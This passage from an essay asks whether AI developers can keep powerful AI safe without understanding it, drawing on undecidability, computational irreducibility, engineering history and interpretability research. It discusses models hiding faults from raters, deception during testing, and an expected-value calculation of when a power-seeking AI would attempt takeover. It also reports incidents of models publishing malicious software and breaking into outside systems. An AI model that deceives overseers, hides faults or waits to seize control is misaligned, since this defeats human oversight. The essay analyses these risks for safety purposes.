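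Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input is L bits long, a tester could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. This is impractical even for short inputs, because 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, allow about 10³⁰¹ possibilities.

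Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding method. A second program, the judge, examines each answer and replaces any it rejects with a standard acceptable one. The combined system can't give an answer that the judge rejects, and we can be sure of this without understanding the network. But they acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. The guarantee offers little protection if the judge fails to recognise malicious code.

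The guarantee also applies to only one answer at a time. An agent runs a network repeatedly in a loop that might never end, so Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent to stop. The counter makes the agent's behaviour decidable, but the judge would still have to assess the whole sequence of answers, since several that each look harmless can together form a harmful plan.

Stopping an AI doesn't stop the effects of what it has already done. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, outside machines could install it whether or not the model was still running. To predict the harm, a tester has to simulate what happens in the world afterwards, possibly long after the AI's last step.

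### Processes that have no shortcut

A forecast is most useful if it arrives before the event. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives the example of a bacterium whose descendants all divide in two every generation. Adding the new bacteria one by one for 20 generations takes 1,048,575 additions, while doubling the total each generation takes 20 steps. Someone who knows the total is 2²⁰ can calculate it with five multiplications.

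The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes allow no such shortcut, and called them computationally irreducible. To find out what they will do after a million steps, an observer has to do about as much computation as the process itself. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change together according to a fixed rule. In rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay the same. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell develops like this:

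```
0000001
0000011
0000111
0001101
0011111
0110001
1110011
```

Rule 110 is simple, but Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. The halting problem therefore applies to it, so no general method can answer every question about its future. Wolfram's broader claim is less secure. Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that Wolfram never made it precise or proved it formally.

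Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that AIs can't systematically jump ahead of irreducible processes any more than people can. If he is right, greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit on prediction, and a powerful AI would have the same difficulty predicting the world that its overseers have predicting the AI.

The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He called a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if people can derive it from the behaviour of the parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". His example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid where a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that glide away. Nobody knew a simple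 way to work out whether it would grow forever, but people ran it and found that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

Bedau's definition helps people who rely on simulation more than those who want understanding first. If a feature is weakly emergent, even someone who knows every rule perfectly can't predict it without running the system. An AI's developers can run their copy of the AI, but they can't simulate the world, because simulating an irreducible process requires the right starting conditions and nobody can measure them all.

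### Features that remain predictable

Even a universal computer can have simple, permanent features. Rule 110 never produces the pattern white, black, white, black, white, which can appear only in the starting row. To see why, number the five positions from left to right and suppose that the pattern did appear in a new row. For position 3 to end up white, one of two things must have been true in the row before:

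- Positions 3 and 4 were white. Position 4 then turned black, so position 5 must have been black. A black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black, but position 4 was white, so position 5 could not have turned white.
- Positions 2, 3 and 4 were black. Position 2 stayed black although position 3 was black, so position 1 must have been white. A white cell with a black cell on its right turns black, so position 1 could not have stayed white.

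Both cases are impossible. If that pattern represented a disaster, an engineer could guarantee that it would never occur after the start, without predicting anything else the automaton does.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, used the absence of this pattern in a broader search for predictable features. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a rule that the blocks would follow. They found one for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. Rule 146, for instance, looks random in detail. But if the row is divided into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow a very simple rule in which a block stays black after three steps only if both neighbouring blocks were also black.

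Suppose a row contains 100 consecutive black blocks, with only white cells elsewhere. The stretch loses one block at each end every three steps, so it is gone after 150 steps. No black block ever appears again, and an observer can know this without running the next million steps.

This supports Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection that irreducibility rules out only the most exact predictions, while scientists usually want less exact ones. But the useful predictions may not be the easy ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no block rule for the other 16 automata, and some of the rules they did find describe very little. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) found that simple large-scale models could predict features of the Game of Life, but only after he too had run the system and fitted them to the results. A model built from the rules for individual cells failed.

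Some important questions about an AI are coarse, such as how much money it will spend in a year, but others depend on a single detail. A model that reveals one password among a million harmless replies may do serious damage, and a description that averages over its replies would omit the leak. Simon argued that people need to know only the relevant properties, but this is of limited help when a tiny detail can be relevant.

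### Yampolskiy's case against control

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose 2024 book is titled *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, has drawn the broadest conclusions from results like these. He argues, roughly, that any explanation of an advanced AI's decisions that people could follow would be incomplete. To support the claim of unpredictability, he cites Wolfram's irreducibility and Rice's theorem in a 2019 *Mind Matters* article. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from halting to any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

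*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Yampolskiy thinks people will get only one chance to control it. He points out that nobody has proved the problem solvable, and that an AI couldn't safely obey every order, because orders can be ambiguous or contradict each other. He concludes that developers might achieve "safer AI" but never AI that is 100% safe.

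The theorems don't establish this. They show that no method works for all programs, or that some processes have no shortcut, but not that the next AI model can't be predicted or controlled. Yampolskiy himself accepts that developers can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and that controlling deterministic systems is "theoretically solvable". CSER's reply also mentions that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program. If that ability made a system uncontrollable, accountants would be uncontrollable too. A defender can answer that accountants are no more capable than the people who audit them, but that argument is about relative capability and gets no support from the theorems.

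Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it. Nobody has yet shown how to control a superintelligence, which is a reason for caution but not proof that it can't be done. Yampolskiy's point about conflicting orders does show that perfect obedience is impossible, but a system that refuses contradictory orders could still be safe.

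His most serious point is that, where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is much better than a one-in-ten risk. But people would live with a superintelligence for a long time. If the chance of catastrophe is p each year, independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

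1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A constant annual risk of 1% adds up to a 63% risk over a century and keeps rising towards certainty. Even a small risk is unacceptable in the long run if it never falls. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. Long-term safety is demanding because the risk must keep falling fast enough, but it doesn't have to reach zero.

Yampolskiy's argument is a reason not to build a superintelligence at all. If he were right, people would have no reason to think that understanding one first would make it safe to build.

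## Whether trial and error can replace understanding

Premise 3 rules out trial and error because some failures of a powerful AI are irreversible. Yampolskiy's warning that people will get only one chance to control a superintelligence is a strong version of this premise. The premise needs a good defence because people have built a great deal of technology by trial and error, often long before anyone could explain why it worked.

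### Steam engines and medicines

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. Steam engines had been draining mines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850, which explain how engines turn heat into work.

Many nineteenth-century steam boilers exploded. One popular theory was that overheated iron turned the water into hydrogen, which then blew up. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested this theory with experimental boilers in the 1830s and rejected it. In 1865 a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000 people. Explosions eventually became rare, as manufacturers used better metal and safety valves and inspectors looked for corrosion. These improvements required some knowledge of why boilers burst, and people got much of it by examining ones that had.

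Grace and colleagues raised medicine as a counterexample to their own argument. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Regulators still approve drugs that work in unknown ways, as long as trials show that the benefits outweigh the harms. The trials start with a few volunteers and small doses. Even large trials can miss rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

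People could tolerate learning by trial and error because they could see the failures, each failure harmed a limited number of people, and the survivors could change the design. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, nearly failed the first of these conditions. It harmed more than 10,000 babies before manufacturers began withdrawing it in 1961. Doctors traced the harm to the drug partly because it caused limb defects that were otherwise very rare. If it had slightly lowered the children's intelligence instead, it might have stayed on sale for decades.

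### How the cycle breaks down

John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that if developers can make AI safe through trial and error, humanity will probably survive, so researchers should concentrate on the ways trial and error could fail. An AI's abilities might jump suddenly, leaving no time for a second attempt, or an AI might behave well in order to deceive its developers. But Wentworth considers some simpler failures more likely, especially those in which problems stay hidden.

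Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon learn to write software that fails without reporting an error. He argues that training a model on people's ratings has the same effect, because it rewards answers that look good to the raters. This can happen even if the model isn't very capable and doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

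Suppose a model has 100 faults, and raters can spot 60 of them. Training removes 54 of those 60 and leaves the other 40 alone. The raters see a 90% improvement, but the total number of faults has fallen by only 54%. Of the 46 that remain, the raters can't see 40. Now suppose training removes only 27 of the 54 and teaches the model to disguise the other 27. The raters see the same improvement, but 73 faults remain. They can't tell from their ratings which case they are in.

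Wentworth calls training on ratings "uniquely terrible" for this reason. That seems too strong, since the model has fewer faults than before in both cases, and developers can look for hidden faults in other ways. He also considers the objection that organisations constantly reward people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. He replies that the problems often come out in a disaster, and that twentieth-century disasters could not easily kill everyone. The argument therefore depends on how much damage a hidden fault can do before somebody finds it.

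Trial and error can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly, and its owner shares the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing it as a generator would not reveal that risk. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, and the harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use.

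Sometimes there is no good measure of success. Wentworth quotes an example from Paul Christiano, who contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether he should. A campaigner can learn to persuade by trying different messages and counting votes, but the count doesn't measure whether Bob made a good decision. Christiano thinks helping Bob decide requires understanding what one is doing and why it should lead to a good result.

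Max Harms replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagined an AI equivalent to about a thousand very clever people, mostly obedient and under constant watch, and asked whether extremely careful developers could improve it step by step until it reliably accepted correction. Harms thinks the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail, but he doesn't think anyone can know that it would. He guessed that a jump in ability had a 25% chance of ruining it, deception 50%, and confusion about the goal 70%. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

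0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

They may well not be independent, since an AI whose abilities jump may also become better at deception. With the same three guesses, the chance of success could be anywhere from zero to 30%.

Harms expected a mostly obedient AI to search its own thoughts for signs of trouble. Wentworth answered that training can reward a model for *appearing* to do this, but doesn't directly reward it for doing it. He wrote that people who measure an easier substitute for what they care about usually "Do Not Measure What They Think They Are Measuring", and should ignore the result. Claude's false account of how it adds is a small example that supports his view. But ignoring such evidence altogether goes too far. If a student with no way to cheat keeps solving harder algebra problems, a teacher has good reason to think the student understands algebra. Testing an AI's intentions this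 way is harder, because an AI that understands the test can pass it for the wrong reasons.

### The first critical attempt

Even if developers find every fault they can, they may have to solve part of the problem without being able to test the solution. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". His 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point by dividing AI development into two periods. In the first, called *Before*, an AI can't kill everyone or prevent people from changing its goals. In the second, called *After*, it could do so if it tried. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

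The book's online supplement, which a commenter quotes under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to making your co-worker Bob the dictator of a country. You could first let Bob play dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out, so his good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

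During his 2015 exchange with Soares, Cannell proposed testing AIs while they are weak. Developers would start with a population of perhaps 100 childlike AIs, keep the safest designs, and test them again as the population grew larger and more intelligent. Another commenter, Eli Sennesh, objected that this works only if safety shown with few resources carries over when the AI has many. He hoped for a design that provably became less certain of its goals as its abilities grew, and so acted more cautiously until people had trained it further. Cannell answered that developers could test whether good behaviour survived each increase in scale, and that nobody can guarantee the safety of future human generations either.

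Cannell's method would show whether safety had carried over at every step so far. Whether it would carry over at the next step would still be a guess, though a better one if many earlier steps had gone well. FourCastNet's poor forecasts of storms stronger than any in its training data are a reason to be cautious about that guess.

Boaz Barak, who wrote the "non-review", similarly argued that in reality there would be many generations of Bobs, who would work as interns, then managers, then mayors. For the book's scenario to happen, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects increasingly large failures, and thinks that if people lose control, it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

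A simple calculation shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose that an AI wants power and thinks it has a chance q of seizing it. Success is worth G to the AI, and failure costs it L because people would retrain it or shut it down. Trying is worthwhile if

qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L/(G + L)

If an AI considers a failed takeover nine times as bad as a successful one is good, it will wait until its chance of success exceeds 90%. Suppose successive models put their chances at 0.1%, 5%, 50% and 95%. The first three will behave perfectly and the fourth will try to take over, so developers get no warning from the earlier models' behavior. But if an AI considers failure only a ninety-ninth as bad as success is good, it will try whenever its chance exceeds 1%. The second model will then make an attempt that will probably fail, and developers will learn from it. A model may also try early because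 it expects a later AI with different goals to seize power first.

So far, models have been more reckless than patient. The ones that broke into outside systems in 2026 made little effort to wait for a better moment, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. This supports Barak's view for now. But developers train against the failures they catch, so over time they may remove impatience more effectively than a tendency to seek power.

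Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky often blurred two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, and that they can't learn anything about alignment before it. Christiano accepts the first but rejects the second. In a later essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky denies that he ever made the second claim. He says that people can learn a great deal from earlier systems and still fail. A commenter on the essay points out that the dispute is then about how much carries over from weak systems to powerful ones, and that the essay's examples can't settle this.

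Premise 3 is true if it means that people can't learn from a catastrophe they don't survive. But trial and error could still be useful before such a catastrophe.

### Two landings on Mars

Engineers who land spacecraft on Mars face a milder version of this problem. Gravity there is about a third of Earth's and the air is about 1% as dense, so nobody can rehearse a complete landing on Earth. Scientific American's *Sky Crane* adds that a radio signal takes roughly 20 minutes to reach Earth and the descent lasts about six, so the spacecraft has to land without help.

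Engineers can sometimes repair a probe by radio after it lands, but Yudkowsky's essay describes how a fault can cut off radio contact. In November 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Similarly, developers can retrain an AI that misbehaves, unless the fault makes it resist retraining.

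NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars on 5 August 2012. At nearly 900 kilograms, it was too heavy for the airbags that earlier rovers had used. Instead, a "sky crane", a hovering rocket stage never before used on Mars, lowered it to the ground on nylon ropes.

Its designers had considerable earlier experience to build on, as Cohen (2013) describes. NASA engineers had passed over a similar idea in 1999 because they feared that the rover would swing uncontrollably, but they learned how to control the swinging while working on the rovers that landed in 2004. The designers invited sceptics from earlier programmes to find fault with the plan, answered their objections a year later, and repeated this until the sceptics were satisfied. They also ran more than two million simulated landings with randomly varied conditions.

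A test of Curiosity's heat-shield material was especially valuable. The team planned to use a material that had worked on every previous NASA landing on Mars, but it dissolved in June 2007, during some of the last tests. The engineers replaced it with one from a mission that had brought samples back to Earth. The earlier landings had given them reason to trust the old material, but Curiosity would put it under greater stress.

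Curiosity landed 2.4 kilometres from its target, well within the range that the simulation had predicted, according to Way's *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation*. But the onboard computer's estimate of local gravity was slightly wrong, so the rover descended about 0.1 metres per second more slowly than the intended 0.75. An equal error in the other direction could have brought its speed to the limit of 0.85 or beyond, and put a heavy load on its wheels and suspension. The team hadn't fully appreciated this danger, although a more detailed gravity model was available. The landing's success therefore owed something to luck as well as preparation.

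The European Space Agency (ESA) tried to land Schiaparelli, a test lander for a later mission, on 19 October 2016. When its parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached the top of its range. The sensor raised a flag, and while the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth.

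The engineers thought the flag would stay up for 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up far longer. If the assumed rate were 165 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would add an error of about 2.5 degrees, while a full second would add 165. The real error was about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down. It then worked out the height from the distance R that the radar measured and the estimated tilt θ:

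height = R cos θ

The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so the software converted a distance of 3.7 kilometres into a height of −3.6 kilometres. Because this was below ground, the software released the parachute and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at 540 kilometres per hour.

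The inquiry's report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), found that the contractor had written its own model of the sensor for the simulator, and that nobody had tested the real sensor at the top of its range after delivery. The simulator also left out the rapid changes in a parachute's open area at supersonic speeds. The engineers therefore expected gentler swinging than occurred and never treated an overloaded sensor as a danger. They had cancelled a drop test on Earth, but it would not have revealed the problem because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound.

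Other engineers knew more about parachutes. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated Schiaparelli's descent with a more detailed model, and the sensor overloaded in many runs. NASA's wind-tunnel tests and earlier flights had also shown that such violent motion was likely. Curiosity had avoided the most violent motion because its low landing site let the team open the parachute at 1.7 times the speed of sound instead of 2.05.

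But ESA could have saved Schiaparelli without understanding parachutes any better. The inquiry thought the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. The software could also have rejected a negative height as impossible. The engineers needed a few particular facts and checks to make the landing safe, but they didn't know which ones they were missing. A success can also leave faults in place for the next mission. ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, said that if the landing had succeeded, they probably would not have found the other weaknesses.

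### What AI developers have instead

AI developers have earlier models to learn from, as engineers have earlier missions, and there are many more models than missions. People also use these models in a huge number of situations that no tester would have thought of. After the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, which did limited damage, Anthropic built a test for the kind of situation it had missed. Failing and fixing worked there much as it had for boilers, though newer models may do better on the test partly because they recognise it.

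Component tests are harder to match, because a trained network doesn't come in separate parts with known jobs, as a lander does with its heat shield and parachute. The safeguards around the network do, so testers can try to break a spending limit, a monitor or the barrier between a simulated network and the internet, and can train a model to attack them. But while a laboratory can expose a heat shield to roughly the stress it will face on Mars, nobody can test a safeguard against an attacker more capable than any that exists.

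Even good tests of each component don't test how the components work together. Popular Science's *Why the Mars Rover Curiosity’s Crazy, Complicated Landing Isn’t So Crazy* quotes a team member who said before the rover's launch that none of the separate parts worried him, but that he worried about "the whole thing."

The Curiosity team also knew the main differences between Earth and Mars, and could put them into equations that hold on both planets. One commenter on Barak's post observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This shows that a new setting doesn't always cause failure, but people can explain why moving a machine to Australia makes little difference. AI developers have no comparable explanation of how a model's behaviour will change when it has a real opportunity to take control, and Bob's mock dictatorship can't give them one.

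Mars engineers can also try again after a crash. Schiaparelli's loss killed nobody, and ESA used the inquiry's findings to prepare its next lander. AI developers can do the same as long as their worst failures remain that limited, but they may not know when that period ends.

Developers also have to use the time well. The inquiry into the Schiaparelli Mars lander found that a shortage of money and pressure to meet the launch date had led to shortcuts. Christiano worries that nothing forces developers to solve alignment before they build a more powerful system. An AI model with an unexplained fault can still be useful enough to sell, whereas a heat shield that dissolves in a test stops the project until somebody replaces it.

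## What understanding would be enough, and how much exists

According to Premise 4, the methods developers use to build powerful AI leave them without an understanding of the result. Developers largely admit this, but the premise is much easier to defend under some meanings of "understanding" than others.

Suppose a bank wants a model to answer customers' questions without ever revealing a password. A regulator could ask the developer for several kinds of knowledge:

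| What the developer must know | What this means for the bank's model |
|---|---|
| The algorithms inside the model | Which internal steps lead it to reveal or withhold a password |
| How training shapes its traits | Why this training produces a model that keeps secrets, even in situations it never met in training |
| What it will do, by any method of prediction | How often it will reveal a password in real use |
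| Why a particular decision is justified | Why the bank can use this model, for this job, with these safeguards |

A developer could have one kind of understanding without the others. If the bank stores its passwords where the model can't reach them, the developer can justify the decision while knowing almost nothing about the model. An engineer who knew every algorithm in the model might still not foresee what customers would type.

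### Soares on AI as a science

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) wrote that "AI used to be a science". Early researchers tried to develop a theory of how thinking works, and failed. Engineers now train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, and most have given up on understanding minds. Soares sees little hope of aligning a smarter-than-human AI without a science of artificial minds.

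He says such a science would let researchers write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks had done before. They could also find a model's strange weaknesses before trial and error exposed them. Several teams with these abilities would have competing theories of how AIs will think as they grow, and regulators could license a more capable system because a theory predicts it will be safe. The account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 falls well short of this, since people could already program addition.

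Soares thinks even a good theory might not be enough, because theories can fail under new conditions. For a satellite in orbit, Newton's formula for the energy of motion is wrong by less than one part in a billion. For a probe travelling at 90% of the speed of light, the true energy is 3.2 times Newton's figure. Astronomers had only small warnings, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A theory of AI minds might similarly fit every laboratory result and then fail when an AI first has a real chance to seize power. Soares also expects that researchers who work out how a network functions will see how to make it more capable before they see how to make it safe. He therefore recommends stopping, and returning to science only as a second choice.

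One commenter on the essay disputed its history, writing that before anyone had working machine intelligence to study, theories were judged mostly by the status of whoever proposed them. The commenter preferred the example of the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, collected their own measurements, and solved steering once their gliders flew well enough to test it. This is a fair point about where knowledge comes from, but a failed test of a powerful AI could endanger many more people than a glider crash, which put only the pilot at risk.

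Another objection is that Soares asks for the wrong knowledge. Engineers would need a network's detailed algorithms to rewrite it as an efficient program, but to train honest models they need to know how training affects honesty. If dependable laws connect the two, engineers could be confident in a high-level trait like honesty without knowing the underlying algorithms, just as farmers bred docile cattle long before anyone knew about genes.

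But farmers wanted their animals to be docile on the farm, where they could see how each generation behaved. AI developers need laws that also hold in situations they can't test, and they don't have them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls it an open question which flaws in training lead to which kinds of dangerous behaviour. For example, a model rewarded in training for cheating on tasks may or may not go on to seek power. The objection therefore shows that developers may not need to know the algorithms, but premise 4 is still true of the knowledge they would need instead.

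### Carlsmith on prediction and mechanism

Carlsmith thinks the central difficulty is making sure that an AI behaves safely the first time it has a catastrophically dangerous option, when nobody can test this directly and a failure might be final. He doubts that not knowing an AI's mechanisms is the fundamental problem. The opacity of networks is one of five things that make the central difficulty harder. The other four are that it can be hard to judge whether an AI has behaved well, to get it to behave well in training, and to set up the right test situations, and that the AI may be trying to mislead its testers. Developers need to solve each of these only well enough to predict the AI's behavior.

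People already trust one another without knowing how brains work. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had that chance. He thinks experimenters can study an AI far more thoroughly than any psychologist can study a person. They can run it on a huge number of prompts, change one detail and rerun it, and compare copies trained differently. He imagines a button that developers could press after each change to get a summary of the model's behaviour across every situation that is safe to test. With enough of this work, he thinks people might come to trust an AI of roughly human ability more than they would trust a person to hold great power. He adds that being as trustworthy as a person may not be good enough.

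The button would not help much with an AI that behaves well to gain power later, because its summary would look the same as a safe model's. Carlsmith accepts this and wants developers to combine behavioural evidence with tools for seeing inside models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that alignment concerns what a model optimises for and so "cannot be fully established without interpretability". This is right if "fully established" means certain, since two models with different aims could pass all the same tests. But interpretability doesn't offer certainty either, so a developer still has to decide how much evidence of each kind is enough.

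The pragmatist view described in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) removes part of this disagreement. A pragmatist treats two explanations as equivalent if they support the same predictions and interventions, even if they otherwise differ. An account of a mechanism is then worth as much as the predictions and interventions it makes possible, which is close to Carlsmith's position. The paper warns that researchers who think this way can claim success on easy tests without addressing whether their explanations hold elsewhere.

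If understanding a model means being able to predict it, premise 4 is true of some behaviours and false of others. OpenAI's forecasts of fairly common misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, but nobody can yet forecast what a model would do with a real opportunity to take control. ARC's calculations from a network's structure would also count as understanding in this sense if they ever worked on trained models, even though no person would understand the network.

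### Hubinger's proposal to test developers

Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) proposed that safety standards should test developers as well as their models. A developer would have to show that it understands what sort of model it has produced, and why. Hubinger argued that detecting deception requires outwitting a capable model that is hiding it, and that developers can avoid this problem by preventing deception from arising. The requirements would become stricter as the model's measured capabilities rose. Developers could use any method, not just mechanistic interpretability, and would still have to run behavioural tests.

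The main obstacle, he admitted, is that it is "very unclear" what proving such an understanding would look like. He considered several existing techniques and found none sufficient.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model's behaviour by scrambling whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if the behaviour stays the same. The claim that the whole model matters for every behaviour also passes, because it leaves nothing to scramble. A commenter replied that Redwood Research, an alignment group, was experimenting with a version that penalises larger explanations. In auditing games, investigators try to tell apart models that differ in some hidden way. Hubinger thought these games measure how good the investigators' tools are, but provide little evidence of how well anyone understands the model a company wants to release.

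Asking developers to predict a model's behaviour seems more natural, but they could do it by training a similar model and watching what it does. Hubinger objects that this produces no additional understanding. That wouldn't matter for Carlsmith's purposes if the predictions were right. Hubinger's better objection, which matters for Carlsmith's purposes too, is that success at predicting behaviour people can test may not carry over to the case they care about, such as whether an AI will turn on them. Nobody can safely give the similar model a chance to turn on them either.

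In a comment under his essay, Hubinger suggested a more modest requirement. Developers would have to explain exactly why each past failure occurred, which might suffice if AI advances slowly enough. Anthropic would have had trouble doing this in 2026, when it backed away from its first explanation of the cybersecurity incidents. The requirement is attractive because it would expose gaps like that one without anyone having to define understanding first. But it can be applied only after a failure, and premise 3 is about failures that leave nobody in a position to explain them.

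### What a decision-maker must understand

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) starts from the person who decides whether to use an AI system. Companies in dangerous industries often write a safety case, a document that sets out the claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe. Writing a good one used to be evidence that the writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues worry that this is no longer true, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write documents that seem coherent but nobody in the company really understands.

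Their method requires the decision-maker to understand the safety argument, the system in its environment, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of others. The last is easy to neglect. A manager could know everything relevant to releasing a model this week and never ask why the release couldn't wait.

Every safety argument also contains simplifications. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for statements known to be inaccurate that help people see how something works. Treating the Earth as flat works for building a house but not for planning a flight across an ocean, so a simplification is "true enough" only for a particular decision. The analysts write out each simplification in the safety argument as a separate claim and look for evidence and objections. They then accept it, reclassify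 it as an assumption that may or may not be true, or record it as a problem that needs an answer. Under this method, the designers of Sleipner A would have had to state their belief that a coarser model of the tricell walls made no difference, and defend it for the new platform.

The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. If it depends only on a test's result, they don't need to understand how the test works. If it depends on knowledge they lack, they must acquire that knowledge, justify relying on someone who has it, or decline to decide. By this standard, nobody has to know a model's algorithms unless the safety argument depends on them.

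Four people tried the method over 12 weeks. Their main test case was an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people and which wants Google's Gemini 2.5 to write their software. The team hoped to reuse a published argument from Google DeepMind that the model wasn't capable enough to do severe harm by scheming. But it relied on oversight inside Google that RobotCorp didn't have. Barrett and colleagues also took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. They withdrew an assumption that overseeing an AI is equivalent to overseeing people, because AIs and people differ in how fast they work and how much they produce.

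The team eventually added controls to the imaginary system and changed the decision RobotCorp faced. The company would first decide whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering evidence, and decide later whether to use the model. This is a sensible result that a conventional safety case might not have produced, but nobody gathered evidence that the controls would work. The team also designed tests of whether a decision-maker can explain the safety argument, challenge it and predict how it would change, but never gave them to anyone. The other trial only sketched how the method might apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The trials show that people can carry out the analysis and that it raises useful questions. They did not test whether it leads to better understanding or safer decisions in a real company.

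### Amodei's race and DeepMind's change of plan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He bet that it would exist within five to ten years, but thought that extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

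A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons help represent several concepts. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to break down the model's activity at any moment into a few "features". One feature Anthropic found responds to music that expresses discontent. Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas activates and combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

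Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, because goals like that "still feel far out of reach". The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had predicted that a detector built from a few of their features would handle unfamiliar kinds of input better than an ordinary detector, because people could interpret what it relied on. In tests, this prediction mostly failed.

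The team now chooses tasks with measurable results and tries the simplest methods first. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to *probes*, which he called boring but effective. Probes are simple detectors that researchers train on a model's internal activity.

Some readers of the announcement were disappointed. One argued that great discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work around its eventual usefulness. This reader thought much of the field had given up on understanding intelligence. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. The team doesn't say the ambitious goal is impossible, and Amodei's goal of detecting most problems requires much less than a complete account of a model. Still, in 2025 the people best placed to judge mostly thought complete understanding was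 a long way off, which is good evidence for premise 4 in its strictest sense.

### Two predictions from inside a model

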